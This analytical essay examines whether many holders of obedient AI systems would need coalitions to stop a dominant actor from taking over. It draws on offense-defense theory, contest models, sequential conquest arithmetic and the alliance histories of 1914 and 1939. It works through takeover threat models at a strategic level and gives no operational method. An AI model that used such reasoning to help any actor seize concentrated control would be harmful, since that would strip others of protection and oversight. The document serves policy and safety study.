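# The Offense-Defense Balance and Whether Dispersed AI Holders Must Coordinate Against a Dominant Power

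## Why the ease of attack bears on resisting a dominant AI power

The offense-defense balance, a concept from international relations, compares how much an attacker must spend to succeed with how much a defender must spend to stop the attack, for a given pair of opponents and a given aim. Political scientists use it to explain why states are only sometimes reasonably safe beside strong neighbors. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since borrowed it to ask whether many people, firms and states, each with a capable AI, could keep one stronger actor from dominating them, and whether they would have to work together to do it.

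A holder is a person, firm or state that has its own AI system, which does what the holder wants. Holders can be as unequal as a student with a laptop and the government of France. A hegemon is an actor strong enough to impose its will on the others, and an aspiring hegemon is trying to become one. It might be a government, a company that trains the most advanced models, or a small group inside either. The assumption that every AI obeys its holder leaves out the danger that AI systems pursue aims nobody gave them.

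### The hope placed in wide distribution

The heads of two leading AI companies have put their hopes in spreading AI widely. Altman (2026), who runs OpenAI, wrote in *Our principles* that either a few companies will use and control superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) or people will hold that power in a decentralized way. Altman called the decentralized future much better and promised to resist the consolidation of power. Naam, in *Two AI futures to choose from*, calls the same alternatives "Singleton" and "Plural". Naam argues that the burden of proof falls on anyone who thinks AI is too dangerous for the plural world, because a century of history shows what over-concentrated power does, while the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments.

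Mark Zuckerberg's August 2026 Meta essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, explains in more detail how distributing AI is supposed to produce safety. It argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they would win cases they didn't deserve to win, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today. Likewise, the sole owner of a superintelligence for cybersecurity could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, people would use it to harden and update their systems, making them all more secure than they are now.

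In court, two equally good lawyers roughly cancel out because a judge decides the case. A computer network has no judge, so giving attackers and defenders the same tool makes it safer only if the tool helps defenders more. The cybersecurity example therefore assumes that AI will favor defense over attack. Zuckerberg supports this assumption by arguing that superintelligence should eventually make most of the world's code verifiably secure, and that the police and the military will get more out of the same models than criminals because they will have more computing power. The argument about computing power is a fair answer to worries about criminals but a poor one to worries about an aspiring hegemon, which is by definition the stronger side and may well command the police and the military.

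*Extreme concentration of power over ASI* (artificial superintelligence), a 2026 post, argues that once many people have AI that can devise new weapons, their safety requires defense to beat offense in every arena where someone might attack. If a few leading actors keep stronger AI to prevent disasters, they can probably use it to defeat everyone else easily. The post finds widely held AI only weakly analogous to privately owned firearms, which cannot defeat an army but can make it harder for a government to oppress people. Its reasons are that AI can produce better AI and new weapons, and that a ruler equipped with it would no longer depend on the loyalty of human soldiers. The post concludes that concentrated control may be the lesser danger, which few advocates of distributing AI would accept.

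### Why it would matter if no coalition were needed

Joint resistance is hard for several reasons. Members of a coalition commit resources to one another's protection, and if they bind themselves too tightly, an ally's war becomes theirs, a hazard known as chain-ganging. Stopping a hegemon also benefits holders who contributed nothing, so each is tempted to leave the work to the others, which is called buck-passing. Mistrust can prevent cooperation even when nobody is tempted to do this, as *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) illustrates with Rousseau's Stag Hunt. Hunters who all keep to their posts will trap a stag and eat well, but if one chases a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but a hunter will chase the rabbit if he doubts the others, and voicing that doubt makes them doubt too. Cooperation is harder in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where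 each player gains by defecting whatever the other does. A single round ends in mutual defection, though players who expect to keep meeting indefinitely may cooperate. Jervis adds that hunters who will starve unless they eat today are likely to take the rabbit even if they trust their companions. By the same reasoning, the weakest holders most need a coalition but are in the most danger if they rely on one that fails.

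Some plans for distributing AI need a coalition without saying so. *On democratizing ASI to preserve civil liberties* proposes giving everyone a personal AI, which developers would then improve in small steps, releasing each new version to everyone before starting on the next. The steps have to be small because of the lag, the time by which a holder's AI trails the strongest AI in existence. A developer that kept the newest model for itself would lose to all the older ones combined. This depends on the millions of separate holders of those older AIs acting together at the moment when each has most reason to let others go first. The post puts the plan's chance of working at 1–10%, and says it would still require a binding international agreement, monitoring of AI chips and a way to shut down a developer that broke the rules.

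A holder can stand alone if it is secure against the hegemon without help from other holders. Holders that could do this would not need to trust one another or sign a treaty.

### Jervis on attack and defense

Jervis studied the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. The severity of the dilemma depends partly on the offense-defense balance. Jervis says the offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own, and the defense has the advantage when the reverse is true.

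Jervis splits the idea into two questions. One is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar the other side spends on forces that could attack. The answer can be expressed as a defense multiplier, the number of units of attack that one unit of defense can offset. A situation is defense-dominant if the multiplier is well above 1 and offense-dominant if it is well below 1. The multiplier affects how rivals arm. If it is 2 and one state adds $100 million in forces, its neighbor can restore its former security by adding $50 million. The first state can answer that with $25 million, and the additions shrink until both sides stop. If the multiplier is one half, each answer has to be twice the size of the last.

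The other question is whether a state, with the forces it already has, does better to strike first or to absorb the first blow. When striking first is better, a crisis pushes each side to attack before the other does. States also expect wars to be short, so they have to recruit allies in advance, a pressure Jervis sees in Europe before 1914. If waiting is better, a state that fears attack prepares to receive it, and several states can do so at once without alarming one another. This matters for holders of AI because a hegemon that could win in days would leave them no time to assemble a coalition after the attack had begun.

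Jervis's boldest claim is that when the defense dominates, small and weak states can hold off larger and stronger ones, or make conquest not worth the effort. Fortifications in some periods were the "great equalizer", as the .45-caliber pistol was in the American West. People who would give everyone an AI hope for nearly the same effect. But Jervis says elsewhere in the article that aggression becomes next to impossible if the defense has enough of an advantage and the states are "of roughly equal size". The two passages are compatible only if the defensive advantage grows with the inequality between the two sides. A threefold advantage will not save an AI holder from an attacker that can spend ten times as much. Easy defense also protects the dominant power, and Jervis notes that a state made invulnerable by superior power has a secure base from which to exploit others.

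### The argument in premises

Put in order, the reasoning from the ease of attack to the need for a coalition runs as follows.

1. Many holders each have an AI that obeys them, and one aspiring hegemon is stronger than any single holder.
2. How easy it is for the hegemon to attack holders comes down to one quantity, the defense multiplier.
3. Where the multiplier is well above 1, it outweighs the hegemon's greater size, so that a holder can afford enough defense to stop it.
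4. How well a holder's defense works depends on that holder alone, and not on what other holders do.
5. Therefore, where defense dominates, each holder can stand alone and nobody needs a coalition.
6. Where the multiplier is well below 1, no holder can stop the hegemon by its own defense.
7. A holder that cannot stop the hegemon by its own defense has no protection except a coalition.
8. Therefore, where offense dominates, holders must build a coalition in spite of its cost.

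The conclusion is that holders need to coordinate against a dominant power only where attack is easier than defense. Premise 6 is fairly safe, because a holder that is poorer than its attacker and gets less for each dollar it spends will lose if the attacker commits its resources. Premises 2, 3, 4 and 7 are much more open to doubt.

There may be no single offense-defense balance between a hegemon and everyone else. The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* illustrates this with invented countries. To seize half of mountainous Nationplace, Countryland must spend three times what Nationplace spends on stopping it, a multiplier of 3. If Countryland wants all of Nationplace, the multiplier drops to 1 because the defenders must spread out. Against the exposed country of Stateground, it is 1/2. The multiplier also depends on who attacks. Nationplace has built its forces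 for offense and could take half of Countryland for a sixth of what Countryland would have to spend to prevent it. Multiplying the figures for the two directions, 3 and 1/6, gives 1/2, so both countries are comparatively better placed to attack than to defend, even though Nationplace can defend itself cheaply.

The term "offense-defense balance" is also loose. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) says it can refer to stability, the extent of damage, vulnerability, coercion or mere difficulty, and that knowing how AI will shift the balance is more useful than judging which side is ahead overall. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* estimates the balance separately for each domain. It rates biology as strongly offense-dominant, cybersecurity as moderately so, persuasion as unclear, and physical defense as dependent on context, but calls these assessments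 speculative. It also proposes a "single domain theorem", by which an attacker who wins in any one domain sufficient for takeover defeats the entire defense. This is true almost by definition, and finding out which domains are sufficient is harder. If any are, a holder's safety depends on the lowest multiplier among them rather than the average.

**Outweighing the hegemon's size.** Of Jervis's conditions, an aspiring hegemon is least likely to meet rough equality. Both sides could also buy forts and pistols, whereas a hegemon with a more advanced AI may find kinds of attack that a holder's older model does not recognize. That lag would lower the multiplier itself, so we could not weigh size and ease of attack against each other as separate quantities.

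**Independence from other holders.** Few holders make their own defenses. Frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, relies on a handful of products and the cloud services that run them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) compares this to the way states at the hubs of economic networks can coerce those who depend on them. At least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week at the start of 2026, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Anyone who uses a model through a company's servers can lose access whenever the company chooses, and that company might be the aspiring hegemon. Open weights, the trained parameters that let people run a model on their own machines, reduce this dependence. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta was opening the weights of one model, Muse Glimmer, with a version of a larger one to follow. Holders who use these models would still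 depend on Meta for the next one.

Much protection also comes from shared defenses, such as software fixes, which protect everyone who adopts them once someone has produced them. A holder who installs a stranger's fix relies on someone else's work without joining a coalition. Dependence can also do harm. In The Course Correct's example, Countryland walls itself off from both its neighbors. Stateground has a secret stock of contagious pathogens and has held back from using them only for fear that they would spread to its own people, a fear the walls remove.

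A holder that cannot block an attack may still deter one by threatening to retaliate. Jervis counts mutual deterrence, where neither side can protect itself, among the conditions that can keep states secure. He also notes that the easier a state is to destroy, the more reason it has to join a larger and more secure unit. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues that only a policy of mutual destruction really restrains offense-dominant technology, and that this policy breaks down as the number of actors grows. It concludes that a central authority must control dangerous systems before anyone distributes them. In the scenario it discusses, the governments of the United States and China hold that authority, and the rest of humanity is subject to their whims.

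## How strong defense must be before one holder can stand alone

The argument from easy defense depends on the defense multiplier being "well above 1". A small illustrative model, with numbers invented to keep the arithmetic easy, can show how high the multiplier has to be against a hegemon of a given strength.

The hegemon has resources H, and each of n holders has resources r. The defense multiplier is d, so a holder who spends everything on defense can offset an attack of size d·r and is safe alone if d·r ≥ H. A coalition of k holders that pools fully is safe if d·k·r ≥ H. Pooling fully means that members can use all their resources to defend whichever member the hegemon attacks. This is a strong assumption about both trust and logistics.

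Suppose the hegemon has resources H = 10 and each of n = 20 holders has r = 1. Each holder then has a tenth of the hegemon's resources, but together they have twice as much as it does. One holder needs a defensive multiplier of at least 10 to stand alone, while all 20 together need only 0.5. At a multiplier of 2, five holders are enough, or ten if they waste half their pooled effort on duplicated work and late decisions.

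Below a defense multiplier of 0.5, the hegemon wins even against all the holders at once. From 0.5 up to 10, holders can be safe only together, and from 10 upward, each can stand alone. Defense becomes easier than attack at 1, but crossing that point does not change whether holders need a coalition. At a multiplier of 5, a lone holder still loses. Holders therefore need a coalition across a wide range where defense is easier, and a coalition cannot save them if attack is easy enough, so the rule that they need one only where attack is easier fails in both directions.

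In general, the threshold for a lone holder is H/r, and the threshold for all holders together is H/(n·r). Dividing the same resources among more holders raises the first threshold but doesn't change the second. If 200 holders shared the 20 units, each would need a multiplier of 100 to stand alone, whereas four holders with 5 units each would need only 2. Advocates of wide distribution can reply that giving people AI adds to their resources rather than dividing a fixed total. That helps if the holders' resources grow faster than the hegemon's, but if both double, the thresholds stay the same.

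Real holders are also unequal, so the same multiplier can leave a large state secure and a small firm unable to defend itself. The firm would then need a coalition, while the state might not.

### Conquest in sequence

These conditions assume that the hegemon can use its full strength against each holder. An army can do that by attacking one country at a time. If it has to attack all 20 holders at once, it must divide its strength among them, and each faces only 0.5 units. A lone holder then needs a multiplier of 0.5, the same as the full coalition needed before, even if the holders have no agreement to defend each other.

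Some attacks can be copied instead. Sending malicious software to 20 targets takes little more effort than sending it to one, so each holder may face all 10 units at the same time. Pooled resources that have to be moved from one victim to the next are then of no use, because every member is under attack at once. Pooling helps only if the members can copy the defense too, as with a software fix. The multiplier may also change as both sides spend more, a possibility that Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe have studied for software flaws.

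An attacker that takes targets one at a time can also gain resources from each. Suppose each fallen holder adds 0.5 to the hegemon's resources, and that five holders have a multiplier of 8 while the other fifteen have 12. The fifteen are safe at first, since 12 is more than the hegemon's 10. After the hegemon takes the five weaker holders, its resources rise to 12.5 and the fifteen can no longer hold out, even though their own defenses haven't changed. This contradicts the premise that how well a holder's defense works depends on that holder alone. To be safe whatever happens to the other 19, a holder would need a multiplier of 19.5, nearly twice the 10 that seemed sufficient at first.

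Delay also makes a coalition harder to build, because whatever the coalition loses goes to the hegemon. The table assumes that all survivors have the same multiplier and pool their resources fully.

| Holders already fallen | Hegemon's resources | Multiplier one survivor needs alone | Multiplier all survivors need together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 15 | 15 | 1.5 |
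| 15 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.5 |

A coalition that could have won at the outset with defense half as efficient as attack needs three times that efficiency once it has lost ten members. Buck-passing is therefore riskier than it looks to a holder that is safe today. In the example, any two of the five weaker holders could have held off the hegemon by pooling, since 8 × 2 = 16.

The model's largest omission is the attacker's losses. To overcome a holder with a multiplier of 8, the hegemon has to commit more than 8 of its 10 units. If it gets them all back, the sequence runs as described. If the fight destroys them, it has less than 2 units left, gains 0.5 and can't take anyone else. Armies fall between these extremes. Malicious software wears out differently, since defenders who have seen an attack may learn to block it. The model also leaves out the cost of holding down conquered people, and it lets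 holders spend everything on defense. A holder that needs half its resources to live on must have a multiplier of 20 to stand alone.

### From a threshold to a chance of winning

Another simplification is that the larger force always wins. Economists who study conflict usually replace this rule with a contest success function, which turns the two sides' efforts into each side's probability of winning. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2025) describes a common version with two parameters. One measures any advantage a side has before either side spends anything, such as better technology or favorable geography. The other, usually written m, measures decisiveness, which is how much a lead in effort raises the probability of winning.

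Each unit of defense counts as d units of effort, and a holder's chance of surviving an attack is (d·r)^m divided by (d·r)^m + H^m. A multiplier of 10, which the threshold rule treated as safe, gives the lone holder only even odds, whatever the decisiveness m. For a 90% chance of surviving an attack, it needs a multiplier of 90 if m is 1, or about 21 if m is 3. Even then, a hegemon that can attack ten times, losing little when it fails, has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

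The less decisive the contest, meaning the lower m is, the more often the weaker side wins. With a multiplier of 1, a lone holder survives 9% of the time if m is 1 and 0.1% of the time if m is 3. A full coalition with a multiplier of 2 outweighs the hegemon four to one, and it wins 80% of the time if m is 1 and 98% if m is 3. As Skaperdas and Vaidya note, modelers typically keep m at or below 1 so that their equations have a well-behaved solution. That convention favors the weaker side, and it is not evidence of how decisive a contest between AI systems would be.

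The threshold rule is an extreme case of the same formula. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, points out that as m goes to infinity, the formula becomes the classic Lanchester equations of combat, in which the larger force, adjusted for fighting effectiveness, is certain to win. Hirshleifer is mainly concerned with whether success depends on the ratio of the two efforts or on the difference between them. The ratio form suits an open battlefield where both sides are fully informed, while the difference form suits conflicts with places to hide, poor information and a victor who gets tired or distracted.

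The choice between the ratio and difference forms matters a great deal when everyone's resources are growing. Suppose one side has 100 units, the other has 50, and both then grow tenfold. Under the ratio form with m at 1, the weaker side's chance of winning is one third before and after. Under the difference form, the odds depend exponentially on the gap in resources. With one of the settings Hirshleifer plots, the weaker side's chance drops from 12% to about two in a billion. A holder whose AI stays half as strong as the leader's while both grow could therefore keep the same chance under the ratio form but lose nearly all of it under the difference form.

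Under the difference form, surrender can also be rational for a weak side. In Hirshleifer's example, one player values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first commits about 66 units of effort and the second commits none, yet the second keeps nearly 7% of the prize because locating and extracting everything takes effort even for an unopposed victor. Under the ratio form, a side that commits nothing loses everything, so surrender is never the better choice. A holder that would need a coalition under the threshold model may therefore prefer to surrender, depending on how much a hegemon would leave it.

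Caruso's *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict* describes a more hopeful result for the weak, which Hirshleifer called the paradox of power. Two sides divide their resources between producing and fighting, and a contest success function determines how they share their total output. The poorer side has more to gain by fighting, so it devotes a larger share of its resources to it. As long as the richer side has less than three times the poorer side's resources, both devote the same absolute amount to fighting and end up with equal incomes. At the ten-to-one gap in the model above, the same equations imply that the poorer side puts everything into fighting, while the richer side uses only about 2.3 of its 10 units. The richer side ends up with 2.3 times the poorer side's income, despite starting with ten times its resources.

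The richer side holds back because fighting uses resources it could put into production. An aspiring hegemon that cares more about control than output has less reason to do so, and the threshold model assumes that it won't hold back.

### When rivalry gives way to dominance

Contest success functions describe a single fight. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) considers in general terms whether a world of many independent holders could last. He defines anarchy as a system in which participants seize and defend resources without regulation from above. A book version (Hirshleifer 2009) lists examples as different as gangs in Prohibition-era Chicago, miners facing claim jumpers in the California gold rush and male elephant seals fighting over females. Hirshleifer treats such systems as a spontaneous order rather than chaos, and they can be stable.

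Anarchy lasts only if fighting has strongly diminishing returns (low decisiveness) and incomes stay above the minimum that participants need to survive. Otherwise it may dissolve into a more organized system such as hierarchy, or into what Hirshleifer calls "amorphy", in which nobody holds resources long enough to defend them, like fish feeding in the open sea.

Even if defense takes few resources, a world of many AI holders may not last, because decisiveness can still be high. If it is, whoever gets slightly ahead after allowing for the multiplier wins nearly everything and can use the winnings to get further ahead. The survival condition also makes it harder to stand alone, since a holder might be able to devote enough resources to defense to keep the hegemon out but have too little left to live on.

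Later work with many players is not encouraging. *Power Consolidation in Groups* (Papazyan 2024) models players as family lines that build up power over generations and use it to compete for resources. Each generation inherits its predecessor's power, some of which decays, and decides how much to add. Power can end up evenly shared, in the hands of a few, or with one player. Competition pushes small societies toward equality, since closely matched players gain most from a little extra power. In large enough societies, competition concentrates power in a few hands, because players who fall behind gain less and less from trying to catch up and so stop investing.

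*The n-player Hirshleifer contest* reaches a related result for a single contest under the difference form. As the contest becomes more decisive, at least two of the strongest contenders keep bidding and any others eventually drop out.

Weaker holders discouraged in this way would have nothing to pool, which would undermine a coalition before anyone tried to form it. But each player in Papazyan's model competes for itself, and the result depends on the difference form and on the rising cost of building up power quickly. The players' incentives would change if they agreed to share the returns on investment, or if latecomers could adopt a shared defense for free.

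### Whether easier attack always makes things worse

So far, a higher multiplier has always helped holders. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe argue that the relationship is U-shaped for states in general, which do best when defense has a large advantage, worst when neither offense nor defense has much advantage, and somewhat better again when attack is very easy. In their model, two identical states choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. War eliminates the loser, and the winner never has to arm again. Their contest success function sets the defender's odds from both states' arms and a balance parameter equal to 1/d.

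When defense is very strong, two states can deter each other with small armies and spend most of their income on other things. As attack gets easier, each must spend more on arms to deter the other. At some point neither can afford enough arms to do so, and they fight. War costs the most when attack and defense are nearly balanced, because extra arms then do the most to change the outcome. If the two sides have equal arms and neither attack nor defense is favored, adding 1% to one side's arms raises its chance of winning by about a quarter of a percentage point. If attack has a ten-to-one advantage, the gain is only about a third as large, because the outcome depends mostly on who strikes first. States then arm less, and wars tend to be shorter and more decisive.

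Bressler and colleagues point to Japan, where hundreds of small states fought for more than a century because no warlord could conquer and hold much territory. New weapons and military organization made conquest easier in the late 1500s, and three successive leaders unified the country, which then stayed at peace for more than two centuries. In China, the state of Qin ended another long period of warring states with a nine-year campaign that relied partly on better siege technology.

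This should not reassure an AI holder much. The benefit at the far end of the U comes from one state conquering the other, which holders are trying to prevent. It counts as an improvement because the model adds up both states' welfare, and because two identical states that attack at the same time have even odds of being the conqueror. A holder with a tenth of the hegemon's resources does not have even odds. The model also covers only two states, so it leaves out the possibility that others would join the weaker side. Bressler and colleagues prefer federation to conquest because it removes the need for arms without a war. They also warn that leaders have often expected quick victories and ended up in years of attrition, and Germany's 1941 invasion of the Soviet Union is among their examples.

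Two side results bear more directly on standing alone. A state may attack even when defense has the advantage, if winning is valuable enough compared with peace. Nobody attacks, however easy it would be, if the losses from war would exceed the value of victory. The threshold model covers whether the hegemon can win, but not what winning would be worth to it. Control over the most powerful technology of the age could be valuable enough to justify an attack at poor odds. A holder would then need defenses that can withstand an attack, because it couldn't count on favorable odds to deter one.

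### One multiplier or many

The most damaging objection to the model is that there is no single d. The Course Correct gives its invented countries different multipliers for different pairs, aims and directions. Suppose we give Countryland 2 units of resources and Nationplace 1. Nationplace has a multiplier of 3 against an attempt to take half its territory, so it can offset 3 units of attack and is safe. But its multiplier against an attempt to take all of its territory is 1, so it can offset only 1 unit and falls. The Course Correct warns that strengthening the defense against limited attacks might persuade Countryland to try to take everything.

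If Nationplace attacks instead, Countryland's multiplier is only 1/6, so its 2 units offset a third of a unit, and Nationplace's single unit is enough to seize half of Countryland. Each can successfully attack the other, and the richer of the two has good reason to strike first. A holder may therefore be able to attack a hegemon successfully and still be vulnerable to attack by it.

Historical cases vary in the same way. Bressler and colleagues note that the English Channel long made Britain harder for France to attack than Germany was. Napoleon's armies moved fast in central Europe by living off rich farmland, a method that failed in poorer Russia. Germany and France had similar tanks in 1940, but Germany put nearly all its armor into ten independent divisions while France spread more of its tanks among the infantry, so attacking was probably easier for Germany. A single tactic can also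 shift the balance either way. Mongol threats of massacre led some enemies to surrender without a fight but strengthened the resolve of the Mamluks, who defeated a Mongol army at Ain Jalut in 1260.

The value of d is also hard to measure. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) observes that evidence on whether offensive advantages cause war lags behind the theory, and that World War I has been both the main source of hypotheses and their main test. We will not be able to get a value of d for AI from history to use in the formula.

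Combining the separate balances into one figure for the whole system does not make the idea work. When Countryland walls itself off, its multiplier against Nationplace rises from 1/6 to 1, and the combined figure for both directions rises from 1/2 to 3. But the same walls might free Stateground to use its pathogens, lowering the combined figure for Countryland and Stateground to 1/50. The Course Correct tries a geometric mean of 3 and 1/50, which is about 1/4, and admits that nobody knows the right way to combine them. The mean hardly matters to Countryland, which Stateground can now destroy. The Course Correct suggests that an alliance with Stateground might solve the problem, in which case stronger defenses would have created a need for cooperation.

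The comparison between a holder's defenses and the hegemon's resources still applies, but it must be made separately for each holder and each way the hegemon could subdue it. A holder can stand alone only if its multiplier exceeds the hegemon's resource advantage in every case. The middle zone also remains, though its edges will differ from holder to holder.

The danger of sequential conquest depends on these differences in defense. In the earlier example, five holders have a multiplier of 8 and fifteen have 12, so the average is 11, which is more than the 10 a lone holder needs at the start. The hegemon could not have taken any of the 20 if each had a multiplier of 11, but it could take all of them because five had only 8.

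## European alliances before 1914 and 1939

Twice in the twentieth century, the same few European powers had to decide how closely to ally against a Germany that might dominate the continent. Before 1914, France and Russia allied so closely that neither could stay out of the other's war. In 1938 and 1939, Britain, France and the Soviet Union each tried to leave most of the fighting to someone else. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, attribute the difference to what leaders believed about attack and defense. Their cases come close to a historical test of the claim that AI holders need a coalition only where attack is easier than defense, since leaders in both periods behaved roughly as that claim recommends.

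### How beliefs about attack shape alliances

Kenneth Waltz's theory explains alliances by the distribution of power among states. Waltz held that states in a world of several great powers are prone both to chain-ganging, or doing too much for their allies, as in the First World War, and to buck-passing, or doing too little, as before the Second. Christensen and Snyder object that a government can't use this theory to predict which mistake it is about to make. They make the prediction definite by adding Jervis's offense-defense balance or, more exactly, leaders' beliefs about it.

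Their reasoning applies to a few powers of similar strength. If leaders expect an attacker to win quickly, they also expect an ally under attack to fall unless help comes at once. Losing that ally would leave them to face the victor alone, so they promise to fight at full strength from the first day, whatever the cause of the war. In making this promise, they also lose their influence over the ally, because its defeat would cripple them too and they can't believably threaten to sit out a war it provoked.

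If leaders expect attacks to stall, they can risk waiting. The victim may well stop the aggressor without help. Even if it doesn't, a long war will exhaust the aggressor, while the states that stayed out keep their full strength.

Jervis shows that European governments learned from the war of 1870 to recruit allies before a war began. Early in that war, Napoleon III of France thought he had plenty of time to bring in Austria against Prussia, but Prussia won too quickly. Other governments then looked for semi-permanent allies in peacetime. AI holders who did the same might have to settle the terms of a coalition before it was clear who the hegemon would be.

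### Tight alliances before 1914

Germany's war plan shaped how the other powers acted. The Schlieffen Plan called for Germany to defeat France quickly and then attack Russia. Alfred von Schlieffen, the general who devised it, knew that modern firepower favored entrenched defenders. But he thought Germany could go around the trenches and use its central position and railroads to defeat its enemies one at a time, beginning with France while Russia was still mobilizing. His mentor, the elder Moltke, had intended to hold a defensive line against France and make only a limited attack in the east, which might have kept a Balkan war local. Schlieffen feared that the French would overrun such a line. Under his plan, Germany would respond to a war in Eastern Europe by attacking France first. The plan also left so few German troops facing Russia that Germany depended on Austria-Hungary in the east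 and had to take risks to keep its ally strong.

France had a smaller population, army and economy than Germany, and its leaders exaggerated the attacker's advantages, so they concluded that they couldn't do without Russia. They gave Russia only lukewarm support in a showdown over Bosnia in 1909, and Russia was just as lukewarm when France confronted Germany over Morocco in 1911. After that, the French worried more that Russia would abandon them than that it would drag them into a Balkan war. When Austria-Hungary mobilized part of its army in November 1912, France was keener on a military response than Russia, whose emergency review had found its stocks too low to fight. Raymond Poincaré, who led the French government, told the Russian ambassador that if Russia went to war, France would too. The French defense minister rebuked the Russian military attaché for Russia's timidity.

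As late as 1910, Russia's general staff expected Germany to strike Russia first in a war over the Balkans, yet it resisted closer military ties with France. Within a few years it expected Germany to strike France first. Some Russians wanted to stand aside while Germany wore itself out in the west. But the change did not reassure Russian planners, who now believed that the French and German offensives would decide the war in the west very quickly, and that a beaten France would make a separate peace and leave Russia to face Germany alone.

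In August 1914, Russia therefore invaded East Prussia before its army had fully mobilized and without waiting for the attacking units' supply trains. Germany moved two army corps away from its western offensive, which may have helped the French slightly at the Marne. Germany also encircled and destroyed a Russian army of 100,000 men at Tannenberg.

Britain, protected by the English Channel and its fleet, limited its initial commitment to about four divisions. It hoped that the French and Russian armies would contain Germany while it saved its own strength. Britain had the best defenses of the powers and, as the theory predicts, the loosest commitments.

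Those who expected a quick decision were wrong. Van Evera explains in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998) that machine guns, barbed wire and trenches gave defenders a large advantage wherever an attack came. Railroads also let defenders bring up reinforcements faster than the invaders, who couldn't use the same railroads because track gauges differed between countries and retreating defenders destroyed the lines.

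France could not stand alone, even though defense was strong. Britain gave up its policy of limited help in 1916, when French resources and morale were close to exhaustion and Russia looked likely to drop out of the war. The mistake before 1914 was promising allies immediate and unconditional help, rather than having allies at all.

### The missing coalition of 1938–39

In September 1938 Hitler threatened Czechoslovakia, an ally of France. The Czechs had 34 good divisions and formidable frontier fortifications, and conquering them would have taken most of the German army and air force. That would have left France with a seven-to-one advantage in the west, where Germany's own fortifications, the Siegfried Line, were only 5% complete. France did not fight. When it declared war over Poland a year later, the Siegfried Line had grown from 517 bunkers to 11,283, and Germany had 35 divisions available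 in the west instead of eight.

In 1938 Britain offered no help in a war to save Czechoslovakia, but in 1939 it guaranteed Poland and decided to enlarge its army. The French expected a significant British force about six months after war broke out. French leaders believed that they would lose a long war alone but could win a defensive one beside a fully mobilized Britain. They preferred to leave the invasion routes through Belgium open rather than extend the Maginot Line, their border fortifications, to the sea, because a finished line might have encouraged Britain not to send an army. Leslie Hore-Belisha, the British war minister, argued that France would finish the line if Britain firmly ruled out sending one.

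France thus kept a gap in its defenses to get an ally. Stronger defenses reduce both a holder's need for help and the help that others offer, which is a problem if the defenses turn out to be too weak. France got little help in return. Van Evera notes that Britain sent four divisions in 1939, when France had 84 and Germany 103.

The British were relying on France in turn. Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister, thought French defenses so strong that Hitler might never attack them, and he expected a long blockade to wear Germany down. This confidence encouraged Britain to do less for the coalition. Confidence in its own air defenses, however, encouraged it to do more. During the Czech crisis, Chamberlain overestimated German bombers and feared for British cities. He then shifted spending from bombers to fighters, and by mid-1939 he believed that a German air attack would probably fail, which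 made it easier for him to guarantee Poland. An AI holder with secure systems might likewise be more willing to help others because it has less to fear from retaliation.

Joseph Stalin gambled more than any other leader on France holding out. In March 1939 he declared that the Soviet Union would not take risks for other countries' benefit, and that the democracies were stronger than Germany. One of his generals, back from the Spanish Civil War, had convinced him that massed tank offensives could not work. Stalin expected France to resist for a long time, or at least to weaken Germany so much that the Soviet Union would come out ahead. When France collapsed in 1940, he asked his colleagues whether the French couldn't have put up any resistance at all.

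Hitler could therefore take his opponents one at a time. Schlieffen had needed a plan to beat all of Germany's enemies in a single war, but Hitler only had to judge whether Germany could beat the next country. Each success also helped supply the next campaign. Germany gained Czechoslovakia's heavy industry, including the Skoda arms works, and by 1941 it was producing 40% of its steel outside its 1937 borders.

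How much such gains matter depends on how far an attacker must outnumber the defender. Van Evera gives the example of a state that outnumbered its rival two to one and then becomes outnumbered two to one. If attackers need three times the defender's forces, the reversal matters little because neither state can conquer the other. If they need only one and a half times as much, the state goes from being able to conquer its rival to being vulnerable to conquest.

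Strong defenses also make it harder to rescue an ally. France could not move its fortifications to Czechoslovakia or Poland. It could help them only by attacking Germany from the west, where it would have faced German fortifications. Jervis points out that a France capable of such an attack would also have been a potential danger to Germany, whatever France intended. AI holders, by contrast, can send each other software fixes without attacking anyone, so easy defense could make some kinds of mutual help easier.

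### What each mistake cost

Christensen and Snyder describe leaders' perceptions of the offense-defense balance before the two wars as "almost exactly wrong", and offer two explanations. First, leaders generalized from the last major war, so those in 1914 expected a short war like those of the nineteenth century, and those in 1939 expected a return to the trenches. Second, armies free of civilian control tend to favor attack, while civilians who want to avoid a large commitment have reason to favor theories of strong defense.

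The tight alliances of 1914 helped turn a Balkan quarrel into a continental war that killed millions, but they did not leave one power in control of Europe. In the late 1930s, the lack of a coalition against Germany let it conquer most of the continent, and the conquered countries could not free themselves without outside help. Van Evera counts only two occasions since 1789 when an unprovoked aggressor overran a great power, even temporarily. The victim was France both times, in 1870–71 and 1940, and outside powers' intervention restored its sovereignty. Holders defeated by a hegemon with the strongest AI might have no comparable power left to rescue them.

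A holder that is unsure of the multiplier therefore has reason to join a coalition it may not need, as long as the terms don't oblige it to fight in every quarrel a member starts. Chain-ganging should also be less of a danger if there are very many holders. It arises where the defeat of one ally would cripple the others, which is plausible among five great powers. Among a million firms and households, the rest would hardly ever think one member's defeat worth a war, so buck-passing is the more likely failure.

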